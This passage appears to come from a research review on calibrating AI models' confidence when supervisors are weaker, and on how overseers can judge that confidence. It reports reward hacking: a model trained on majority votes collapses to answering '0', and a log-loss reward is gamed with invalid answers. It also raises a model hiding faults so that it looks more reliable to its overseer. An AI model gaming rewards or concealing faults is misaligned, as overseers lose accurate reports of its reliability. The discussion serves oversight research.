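Burns and colleagues also tried bootstrapping, in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises an even larger one. On chess puzzles, they used two intermediate models and new puzzles at each step. This recovered more of the accuracy gap than direct supervision did, especially for the largest students. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on the chatbot comparisons.

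The type of label determines what each model can pass to the next. Hard labels, as in chess, give only the supervisor's answer, so they can pass on its mistakes but not its confidence. If the first supervisor gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and each student corrects some of the errors it receives and adds none of its own, the number of errors falls at each step.

| | Errors copied | Errors corrected | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
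|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 15 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Second student | 12 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.97 | +0.09 |
| Third student | 11 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.99 | +0.10 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Each student's confidence measures its agreement with the previous model, and errors that one student has copied are likely to be easy for the next to copy. The third student's confidence is almost 1 because it can match nearly all of the second student's labels.

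Soft labels should have the opposite effect. At each step, the student's gap (confidence minus accuracy) is at most the supervisor's gap minus the gain in accuracy. Over the whole chain, the last student's gap is therefore at most the first supervisor's gap minus the total gain in accuracy. If the first supervisor was calibrated at 70% accuracy and the last student reaches 89%, that student is underconfident by at least 19 points.

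Errors persist most when every model in the chain would make them independently. A likely example is self-bias, the tendency of language models to favour their own output, for which Huang and colleagues cite several earlier studies. If models with this bias chose the training examples at every step, each would favour text that resembles its own. A student could easily learn this pattern, and the next supervisor would confirm it. This effect on a chain is an inference from how single models behave.

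### Rewards from majority votes and from confidence

Reinforcement learning can also use a model's own labels. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model answers each question several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the majority. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, report that majority-vote rewards raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points across seven models.

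Some of that gain can come without the model learning anything new. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model gives its likelier answer 60% of the time. If that answer is right on 60% of questions, the model is calibrated when confidence is measured by agreement between samples. A single randomly drawn answer is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If training makes the model give its likelier answer every time, accuracy rises from 0.52 to 0.60. Agreement rises from 0.60 to 1.0, but the likelier answer is still right on only 60% of questions, so the gap between agreement and the accuracy of that answer goes from zero to +0.40.

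*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a general version of this, in which majority-vote rewards drive the probability of the most likely answer to 1 whether or not it is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that taking more samples makes the vote settle more reliably on the model's most likely answer but can't correct that answer. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over 101 samples is wrong about 98% of the time, and a decisive wrong majority looks exactly like a reliable label.

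Other methods reward confidence directly, for example by rewarding the model for low entropy. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that this improved reasoning and that confidence correlated with accuracy on its tasks, a correlation the method depends on. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared rewards based on votes and on confidence, and found that all of them sharpen the model's initial preferences. Performance rose and then fell with every method, and the timing of the decline depended mainly on the starting model.

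*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case from one run. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions with majority-vote rewards ended up answering "0" to unrelated problems, after working out the correct answers in its reasoning. Its samples all agreed, so it received the full reward, and its confidence in those wrong answers, measured by agreement, was 1.0.

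Wrong votes may do less harm than these examples suggest. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared the training updates produced by majority votes and by true answers on five models. After correcting for sampling noise, the updates pointed in the same direction. A training step combines many questions, so errors specific to one question largely cancel. Flipping 30% of the rewards at random also left the direction intact, but flipping the same share by a shared rule did not. The random flips resemble unpredictable errors, and the rule-based flips resemble predictable ones.

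That result is about the direction of single updates, and training on true answers still ended ahead over a full run. Even rewards that matched the true ones would not guarantee good calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on correct answers causes overconfidence because it pushes all the probability onto answers that earn the reward. Some of the overconfidence after majority-vote training may therefore come from reinforcement learning rather than from wrong labels.

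A model's own labels can improve its calibration if they concern its confidence instead of the answer. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), four small models learned from their own judgements of whether their answers were right, which cut their ECE by 56% to 78% without any trusted labels. This worked because the models were better at judging answers than at producing them. A model doesn't have this advantage on questions where it misjudges its own mistakes.

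## Can a strong model be recalibrated without trusted labels?

A strong model can be recalibrated without trusted labels only if something else takes their place, because untrusted labels and the student's outputs cannot show how often the student is right. Apart from training on a model's own judgements of its answers, the remedies use information from outside the model: a small set of trusted labels, the error rate of the untrusted ones, a program that marks answers, or a second model whose confidence there is reason to trust. Methods that instead select the most reliable weak labels have made students more accurate, but the experiments include no calibration figures for the students.

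### A few trusted labels

Temperature scaling is the most common repair, and it can manage with few labels because it fits a single number. It works on the odds, c/(1 − c), of a stated confidence c:

new odds = (c/(1 − c))^(1/T).

The developer picks the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled questions. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.9 on 200 such questions and it gets 150 right. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, while an accuracy of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. Since 3 is the square root of 9, the best temperature is 2. That temperature lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.91 and one of 0.6 to 0.55.

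With 200 labels, the model's true accuracy could be between about 0.69 and 0.81, so the right temperature could be between about 1.5 and 2.7. More labels narrow that range but don't help with confident mistakes, because temperature scaling never changes an answer or the order of the confidences. If a student has copied its supervisor's predictable errors at a confidence near 1, those errors still rank among its most confident answers after scaling.

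Trusted labels can also improve the supervisor's labels before the student learns from them, as with Brown and Russell's probe. The trusted labels can come from a different dataset. *Trust Functions* trains a small network to predict whether a weak model's answer is right, using the model's activations at the end of that answer. After training on one multiple-choice benchmark, the network had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.92 on others. On two sets of mathematics problems its ECE was 0.11 and 0.14, and its predictions got worse when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

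### A known error rate

As in the Laya experiment, temperature scaling on unreliable labels calibrates a model to those labels, so random labeling mistakes leave the model underconfident. Penso found that the chosen temperature rose linearly with the share of wrong labels.

His correction relies on the fact that calibration needs only the accuracy of each group of answers, so nobody has to work out which labels are wrong. Suppose a share ε of the labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other K − 1 possible answers. The formula that undoes the shrinkage of a single probability under symmetric noise then also turns a group's rate of agreement with the labels into its accuracy A:

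A = (agreement − ε/(K − 1)) / (1 − ε − ε/(K − 1)).

The noise-corrected calibration error is the absolute difference between this estimate and mean confidence, averaged over equal-sized groups of answers. Penso's method picks the temperature that minimises it. For example, suppose each question has five options, 20% of the labels are wrong, and a group of answers with confidence 0.8 matches the labels 65% of the time. The group looks overconfident by 0.15, but its corrected accuracy is (0.65 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.05) = 0.80, which equals its confidence, so it is calibrated.

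Penso tested the method on medical images, where 20% of the labels in the set used to choose the temperature were wrong. The table gives the ECE for one network architecture, ResNet-50.

| Images | No adjustment | Temperature from wrong labels | Noise-corrected temperature | Temperature from clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.5% | 11.8% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Skin lesions | 1.7% | 16.5% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
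| Colon tissue | 11.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

Ordinary temperature scaling was worse than no scaling on all three datasets, while the corrected version did almost as well as scaling with clean labels. The corrected version used the true error rate in this test. When Penso estimated the noise from the unreliable labels, the correction still helped on most datasets, but it could fail on the chest X-rays, more than 60% of which belong to the class "no finding". With 5% wrong labels there, the corrected temperature gave an ECE of 12.9%, compared with 5.7% for the uncorrected one.

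Knowing the label error rate is enough to correct for random errors, but not for mistakes that the student has learned from a weak supervisor. The formula assumes that, given the true answer, label errors are independent of the model's answer. This assumption fails when the same supervisor trained the student. Suppose there are two possible answers, the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time, and the student copies all its labels, including the mistakes. Their agreement is 100%, and the formula gives an accuracy of (1 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 1.33, which Penso's algorithm caps at 1. The correction would therefore treat a confidence of 1.0 as calibrated, although the student is right only 80% of the time.

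### A program that marks answers

In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can often mark as many attempts as training requires. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use this to train accuracy and stated confidence together. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward for a right answer:

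reward = z − (c − z)².

Here c is the stated confidence, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At confidence 0.6, a right answer scores 0.84 and a wrong one scores −0.36. If an answer has probability p of being right, stating confidence p gives the highest average score, which is p². The model can therefore raise its average score both by stating accurate confidence and by finding better answers.

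Not every proper loss gives this result. With log loss as the penalty, an honest answer with a 34% chance of being right scores about −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0 scores 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores better until the chance of being right passes about 65%. Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a toy prediction task. The model trained with log loss gave an invalid answer at confidence 0 almost every time, so its ECE and accuracy were both 0.00. With the Brier penalty, accuracy was 34.4% and ECE was 0.02. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the Brier penalty being capped at 1.

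RLCR has trouble with models that rarely state low confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* finds that each of three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its answers. Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence value only when the model states it. If a model states 0.95 in 99% of its attempts, the training signal towards all other values combined is at most 1% of the difference in reward between the best value and the worst.

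The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use a wider range of values before reinforcement learning begins.

1. The model attempts each training question 50 times, and a checker marks the attempts.
2. Each attempt receives a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the attempt's own mark. If 20 of the 50 attempts succeed, the right ones get 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. The average target is still 0.4.
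3. The trainer draws equally many attempts for each target value. Otherwise extremes would dominate, because 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1.
4. The model learns the confidence figure from all of these attempts but the reasoning only from the correct ones.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematical and eight general-reasoning benchmarks. Each cell gives accuracy, AUROC and ECE, in that order.

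| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3%, 0.72, 34.4% | 45.4%, 0.66, 46.9% |
| Reward for right answers only | 64.2%, 0.73, 31.5% | 43.9%, 0.64, 51.5% |
| RLCR | 65.3%, 0.82, 14.5% | 44.0%, 0.69, 31.2% |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2%, 0.86, 8.6% | 45.7%, 0.71, 18.2% |

Better calibration did not lower accuracy here, except when CalibSFT was used without reinforcement learning, which lowered accuracy in mathematics by 0.8 points. RLCR was slightly more accurate than training on right answers alone, and the extra stage added almost two points more. The extra stage also improved calibration and discrimination in four other reinforcement learning methods that reward good confidence estimates.

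The last column matters most for tasks whose answers nobody can check. Calibration learned on mathematics problems with checkable answers partly carried over to other subjects, where ECE fell from 46.9% to 18.2%. The remaining error is large for a model with 45.7% accuracy.

All of this depends on the checker being right. If a weak supervisor marks the answers, the same reward teaches the student to state how often the supervisor will approve them rather than how often they are correct. CaOPD would have the same effect.

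### A weaker model that is better calibrated

Pretrained base models are often less accurate but better calibrated than the assistants developers make from them. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a weaker, better-calibrated model as a reference to correct the stronger one. Both models answer the same unlabelled questions, and the method checks their probabilities for contradictions.

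In their example, two forecasters estimate the chance that an investment will double in value. The stronger one says 10% for half of the investments (group A) and 70% for the other half (group B). The other forecaster, the reference, is known to be calibrated and says 50% every time. The stronger forecaster's estimates imply that 40% of all the investments will double, while the reference's imply 50%, so they cannot both be calibrated.

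Two forecasters are mutually calibrated if some set of outcomes, consistent with the pairs of probabilities they gave, would make both calibrated. Checking this requires no labels. If the check fails, the method changes the stronger forecaster's probabilities as little as possible to make the two mutually calibrated. Suppose a calibrated reference forecaster gives 50% for every case in two equal-sized groups, A and B, while the stronger forecaster gives 10% in A and 70% in B. The true rates a and b must average 50%, so a + b = 1. The pair on that line closest to (0.1, 0.7) is (0.2, 0.8), so the corrected forecasts are 20% and 80%.

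We don't know the true rates, but the correction lowers the Brier score by the same amount whatever they are.

| True rates in A and B | Brier score before | Brier score after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0% and 100% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The constant gain of 0.01 comes from Pythagoras' theorem. The step from (0.1, 0.7) to (0.2, 0.8) meets the line of possible truths at a right angle. For any point on that line, the squared distance to the old forecasts therefore equals the squared distance to the new ones plus the step's squared length, 0.02. Each group contains half the investments, so the average gain is 0.01. With more groups and answers, the possible truths form a convex region instead of a line, and the average gain is at least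 the average squared distance moved. The same argument works for other proper losses, with a Bregman divergence in place of squared distance.

Improvement is guaranteed exactly when the two models are not mutually calibrated. If they are, the stronger model's probabilities are already correct in at least one possible world, and any change would increase a strictly proper loss on average in that world. If they are not, the stronger model lies outside the region of possible truths, and moving it to the nearest point of the region brings it closer to every truth inside. Kong and colleagues connect this to a result in economics that a trader can make a sure profit by betting with two forecasters only when they are not mutually calibrated. For example, a trader could buy a ticket that pays 1 if the investment doubles, paying the stronger forecaster an average of 0.40, and sell it to the reference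 for 0.50, for an average profit of 0.10 whatever happens.

The guarantee covers the proper loss but not ECE, which fell in only one row of the table. It also does not cover errors that cause no contradiction. A forecaster who said 30% and 70% would be consistent with the reference, so the method would not change those figures even if the true rate was 50% in both groups.

### The experiments with 8-billion-parameter models

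Kong and colleagues applied the method to three open model families, using each base model as the reference for its own assistant. Their loss is the negative of the RLCR reward. They fitted the correction on 1,531 exam questions or 9,741 common-sense questions, without using the answers. Once fitted, the correction needs only the assistant's output, so the base model doesn't have to be run again. The table gives ECE on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Redux (a cleaned-up version of MMLU) and CommonsenseQA.

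| Model and test | Base model | Assistant | Corrected without labels | Average of the two confidences | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Redux | 3.1% | 12.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3, CommonsenseQA | 6.1% | 13.6% | 6.4% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| LLaMA 3.1, MMLU-Redux | 2.1% | 25.3% | 13.4% | 10.1% | 3.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1, CommonsenseQA | 3.6% | 21.0% | 10.5% | 6.1% | 4.7% |
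| Ministral 3, MMLU-Redux | 5.3% | 16.6% | 2.2% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Ministral 3, CommonsenseQA | 13.5% | 16.9% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 11.1% |

The correction cut ECE by more than 40% in every case and changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. It beat temperature scaling with labels in three of the six cases. It did worst on LLaMA, because the base model assigned low confidence to an unusually large share of its answers and so provided poorer information.

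Averaging the two models' confidences, a much cruder method, did about as well as the projection or better in five cases. It has no guarantee and requires running both models on every question, but the result suggests that most of the benefit comes from having a good reference and not from the projection. DACA, an earlier label-free method, fits a temperature that brings the assistant's confidence close to the base model's on questions where their answers agree. It did better than the projection on LLaMA, with 4.5% and 7.4%, and no better or clearly worse elsewhere.

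Kong and colleagues also tried replacing the assistant's confidence with the probability that the base model gives to the assistant's answer, which is what a student would learn by matching a weak supervisor's soft labels. This can lower confidence too much. For Ministral on CommonsenseQA, ECE rose to 24.6%. The base model's mean confidence was at most 0.83 and the assistant was right 75% of the time, so overconfidence alone can't explain an error that large. The base model's low probabilities had also made the assistant underconfident on some questions.

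### How good does the reference have to be?

In the investment example, the correction raises the average forecast from 40% to 50%. If the reference is wrong and only 40% of investments double, the stronger forecaster was right on average, and the correction makes its Brier score worse by 0.01. The correction breaks even if 45% of investments double, halfway between the two averages. The reference can therefore be imperfect, but it has to be closer to the true rate than the model's average forecast is.

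Kong and colleagues prove a more cautious version. The improvement is at least A − B√ε, where A is the gain that a perfect reference would guarantee, B measures how far the correction moves the forecasts, and ε is the reference's calibration error. For the investments, this bound guarantees a gain only if the reference is within a quarter of a percentage point of the truth, although an error of almost five points would do no harm. The experiments also suggest that the method can work with a worse-calibrated reference than the bound allows. Ministral's base model had an ECE of 13.5% on CommonsenseQA, but the correction still reduced the assistant's ECE from 16.9% to 5.7%.

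A calibrated reference may fail to correct a strong model's overconfidence on questions that are too hard for the reference. On a question with four options, it might give each one 25%, which implies only that each letter is the right answer a quarter of the time. A strong model that spreads its answers evenly over the letters meets that condition at any level of confidence, so it could state 97%, be right 60% of the time and receive no correction. Kong and colleagues tested a dummy reference of this kind, which shuffled the options and gave them all equal probability. For Qwen on CommonsenseQA it left ECE at 13.5%, and in the other five cases in the table it removed at most a tenth of the error.

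A reference model is worse if its confidence doesn't fall on questions it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose it gives a confidence of 0.8 on every question and is right on 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones. It is calibrated on an even mix of the two, but overconfident by 0.15 on the hard questions alone. Correcting a strong model against it on those questions could raise the strong model's confidence when it should fall. Base models may well have this problem, since they tend to lose their calibration on mathematics questions they answer step by step.

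The experiments can't settle this, because the base models used as references were not much weaker than the assistants they corrected. They were at most seven points less accurate, and Qwen's base model was slightly more accurate on CommonsenseQA.

Checking a reference also requires trusted labels. To show that the base model had a lower ECE than the assistant, Kong and colleagues needed on average between 48 and 197 labelled questions in eight of nine combinations of model and test, and 750 in the ninth. An overseer with 200 trusted labels on the relevant questions could use them directly for temperature scaling. The method is therefore most useful when there is good reason to trust the reference without testing it, but that reason is weakest for questions that nobody can mark. The method also suits multiple-choice questions better than open-ended ones, because the computation grows with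 the number of possible answers.

### Choosing which weak labels to use

*Trust Functions* uses a network to estimate how likely each weak label is to be right, and trains the strong student only on the labels with the highest estimates. Students trained this way came close to the performance of students trained on true labels. On five multiple-choice benchmarks, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 supervisor was right 52.6% of the time. Its 14-billion-parameter student reached 86.0% with randomly chosen weak labels, 87.1% with selected ones and 87.0% with true labels. On chess puzzles, training on selected labels gave 44.1%, compared with 39.9% for true labels, partly because some moves the dataset counted as wrong were strong alternatives.

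*Trust Functions* reports ECE for the network that selects the labels, but only accuracy for the students, and selection could make the students overconfident. About 98% of the selected labels on the multiple-choice questions were right. If the student learned a confidence of 0.98 from them and kept it on the test, where it was right 87% of the time, it would be overconfident by 0.11. A random sample of questions with true labels would include hard ones, which can teach a student when to be unsure. The filter tends to remove hard questions, and on chess it clearly favoured easier puzzles.

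Selection can also depend on whether the student can answer the question. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train a classifier to predict this. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, the method raised accuracy from 88.1% to 90.6% on science questions and by about 2.5 points on two reading comprehension tests.

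They report no calibration figures for the students either. Training on a model's own answers is a form of self-training, so it probably raises confidence. If the classifier is calibrated, one in five of the answers near the 0.8 threshold is wrong, but each would count as certain when used as a hard label. The added confidence might offset the underconfidence that soft weak labels tend to cause, or it might make the students overconfident.

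The classifier also needs trusted labels, although they can come from another subject. After training on ARC, a set of school science questions, it had an AUROC of 0.89 on other science questions and about 0.80 on reading comprehension. On school mathematics its AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than chance, so it did not distinguish the mathematics questions the student should answer itself from the rest.

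## How far can an overseer trust a strong model's stated confidence?

An overseer who cannot check every answer might use a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to accept unchecked, which to review, and how much weight to give the model's advice. These uses depend on different properties, so a model suited to one may not be suited to another.

Suppose an overseer accepts 1,000 answers that a model gives at 95% confidence. About 50 of them are wrong if the model is calibrated, but about 200 are wrong if its accuracy at that confidence level is really 80%. Say a review costs $1 and catches any error, while a missed error costs $10. At the stated 5% error rate, accepting an answer without review costs $0.50 on average, which is less than the cost of a review. At a 20% error rate, it costs $2 on average, so the overseer should have reviewed every answer.

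Choosing what to review requires only discrimination. An overseer with time for 100 reviews wants the wrong answers to be among the 100 with the lowest confidence, and the exact confidence values don't matter.

To combine a model's advice with its own evidence, an overseer needs the model's stated confidence to be accurate. Suppose a question has two answers that are equally likely in advance. The overseer's evidence gives the model's answer a 30% chance, and the model, working from separate evidence, states 95%. Multiplying the odds (3 to 7 and 19 to 1) gives a combined probability of 89%. If the model is right only 80% of the time when it states 95%, the combined probability should be 63%.

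An overseer needs only a few checks to tell whether the model's accuracy is 95% or 80%, but the checks must be reliable, and reliable checks are hard to get. The overseer could mark a random 50 of the 1,000 answers and flag the model if six or more are wrong. This rule would flag the model about 4% of the time if its accuracy were 95%, and about 95% of the time if it were 80%.

### Marking a student with its supervisor's labels

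The obvious substitute is a set of labels held back from training, produced by the same supervisor that trained the model. Suppose the supervisor answers 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and three student models answer the same questions.

| Student | Confidence | Agrees with supervisor | Right | Gap by supervisor's labels | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every label | 1.0 | 100% | 80% | 0 | +0.20 |
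| Always right, and certain | 1.0 | 80% | 100% | +0.20 | 0 |
| Always right, but learned the average label | 0.8 | 80% | 100% | 0 | −0.20 |

On this test, the student that copied every one of its supervisor's mistakes looks perfectly calibrated even though it is overconfident by 0.20, and the student that is right where its supervisor is wrong looks overconfident by the same amount. A developer who used the test to choose between them would pick the wrong one.

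In general,

true gap = measured gap + share of errors copied − share of errors corrected.

For a student that is calibrated to hard labels, the measured gap is zero and this becomes the p − r rule. The overseer knows the first term on the right but not the other two. Sending an expert only the cases where the student and supervisor disagree doesn't solve the problem either, because the copying student never disagrees with its supervisor. A second supervisor would help only if its mistakes were largely unrelated to the first one's.

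### Supervisors who have seen the model's answer

People might mark answers better if the model helps them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments in *Confirmation bias*. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability on their own, questioned GPT-3.5 about the problem, and then revised their answer. They knew the model was usually right. It had correctly answered three of each person's four questions when asked directly.

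People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and people ended up with the right answer in 72 of them. For overall accuracy to be 71%, they must also have rejected about 100 of the model's 576 right answers. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people noticed it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what they had learned.

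Marking the model against these people's final answers would have put its accuracy at about 77%, close to the true 75%. But more than half of the answers marked wrong would have been right, and 120 wrong answers would have been marked right. Such labels could therefore give a good estimate of the overconfidence gap while poorly measuring discrimination, which is how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The people's unaided answers would have given a worse estimate of the gap. If their mistakes were unrelated to the model's, they would have agreed with it only about 53% of the time, so a calibrated model would have looked overconfident by more than 20 points.

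The conversations did give people some information about whether the model's answer was right. People typically multiplied their odds on the answer by 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who knew only that the model was right 75% of the time would have multiplied their odds by 3 in both cases.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They did better than the other half where the model was wrong, but not overall, and their Brier score was worse (0.376 against 0.329). Recchia and colleagues attribute the worse score to the other half deferring more confidently to a model that was usually right. A supervisor's good score can therefore reflect deference more than checking.

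The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer by GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. After their research, people in both groups became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This also held in a second wave that paid a $15 bonus per right answer.

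Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Misleading evidence may also have contributed, since the easily found sources could support wrong answers to the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Ten people who researched the questions without any AI answer also averaged 73%, but two of them beat all 106 assisted participants. Neither experiment gave people the model's stated confidence, so neither shows whether a calibrated figure would have made them more careful.

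In an earlier study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who consulted a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual exam questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. This strategy can outperform the model only as long as people know things that the model doesn't.

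### Weak critics

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers, a weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The criticism only has to point the revision in a useful direction, so the critic doesn't need to know the solution.

With a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on following precise instructions. In another pair of models, the score on contest mathematics rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems out of 60.

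The experiments don't show how much of this came from the critiques, because they include no run in which the strong model revised its answer without one. On the instruction task, the researchers also reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. With 16 attempts per prompt, the model still succeeded at least once on 88.0% of prompts, compared with 77.8% when it never revised. Much of that gain may come from having a second try. On the science questions, the model did no better with such critiques than with none.

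Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to behave as if it had received the critique. They kept only critiques that led to a right answer, which requires true labels. Accuracy on science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% after the last epoch.

The critique study didn't measure calibration. Its model learned from a copy of itself that could see the critique, much like the students whose teachers had seen the answer, so it could become more confident than its accuracy justified. Even if critiques improve the answers, an overseer can't use a critic to test the model's confidence in its revised answers if the critic can't tell which of them are right.

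### Experts as the yardstick

Some work can be judged only by expert opinion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each set of three proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair. Guessing would produce a match 50% of the time.

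| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion made strong confidence more informative but didn't raise agreement overall. The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, though, and could easily be off by ten points. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher saw a large difference in quality. They estimate that other researchers agree with those labels 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time.

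Agreement between researchers gives a rough idea of how accurate such labels could be. If every comparison has a right answer and two researchers each find it independently with probability g, they agree with probability g² + (1 − g)². Agreement of 68% corresponds to g = 0.80, and agreement of 77% to g = 0.87. A flawless judge who was certain of every choice would therefore match 87% of the labels in the set with 77% agreement, and would look overconfident by 0.13. If the researchers share some mistaken views, their agreement overstates their accuracy, and the judge could look even more overconfident. Each model's score is also uncertain by about ten points either way because it is based on 92 comparisons.

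The reasons for disagreement matter too. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, a kind of mistake that averages out over many raters. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and running the proposed experiment could settle many of these disagreements. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. No experiment can settle a difference in weighting, so a model's confidence in such a judgement can be calibrated only as a prediction of what people will prefer.

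### Labels that come from events

Forecasts can be checked against what happens, without relying on a weak supervisor's judgment. If a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing by June, the outcome is known by July. Many such outcomes can be used to calibrate the model or test its calibration, as in Brier's rain forecasts. The same applies to predictions about whether a drug will work or a bridge design will hold.

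The main drawback of testing a model's confidence on forecasts is the wait. Developers replace their models every few months, so by the time a forecast about next year can be scored, few people will still be using the model that made it. Questions about past events can be scored immediately, but the answers may be in the model's training data. Forecasts can also be related, and two hundred predictions that all depend on the same election provide little more evidence than one.

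People also act on forecasts. If a model warns that a pump has an 80% chance of failing and engineers replace the pump, the failure never happens. If an evaluator scores the warning without accounting for the replacement, the model looks overconfident.

The overseer's record of outcomes may also be incomplete. Suppose an overseer accepts 1,000 pieces of code at a stated confidence of 95%, and 200 of them contain a serious fault. If only a quarter of those faults come to light within a year, the overseer sees 50 failures, the number expected from a calibrated model. A model that was good at hiding faults would appear even more reliable. The tampered video of the diamond raises the same problem, because the overseer learns of an outcome only through some instrument or report.

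### From questions people can mark to questions they cannot

When neither people nor later events can show whether a model's answers are right, the overseer has to extrapolate from the model's calibration on questions that can be checked. Those questions are probably easier on average, so the overseer also needs to know whether the model's confidence falls as fast as its accuracy when questions get harder.

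On harder tests, some open models' confidence falls much less than their accuracy. Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B was 34 points less accurate on Zhang and colleagues' science questions than on their tool-use test, but only 7 points less confident. An overseer who had measured the gap between confidence and accuracy on tool use and subtracted it from every stated confidence would have expected 57% accuracy on science, still 26 points too high. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 8B was about as confident on school mathematics, where it was usually wrong, as on a science test where it was usually right. The tests in both comparisons differ in subject as well as difficulty, so difficulty may not fully explain these results.

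Training can improve how well calibration transfers between subjects. When Qwen3-8B learned calibration on mathematics through CalibSFT, it partly carried over to other subjects. The model may have a general internal signal for when it is likely to be wrong, which training on one subject teaches it to report in all of them. Or it may have learned cues that correlate with difficulty in mathematics, such as a long chain of reasoning. Those cues could fail without warning on a legal argument or a research plan.

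To test this, researchers could imitate the overseer's position by calibrating a model using only questions that non-experts can mark. They would then measure the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy on harder questions in the same subject that experts can answer. A small gap would make it more plausible that calibration also extends to questions that experts can't answer, but this would still be an extrapolation.

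### What is known about current models

Few calibration figures exist for the strongest models. Zhang and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy on science questions for leading models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi. Almost all were overconfident, and greater capability didn't eliminate the problem.

Developers more often publish error rates. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that a few hours later this figure had changed to 2%, and the previous model's rate had changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said that its fixes to the post gave its best estimate of the performance available to users. A hallucination rate doesn't show how confident the model said it was when it made errors. A model that is wrong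 2% of the time could state 80%, 98% or 100% confidence on every answer.

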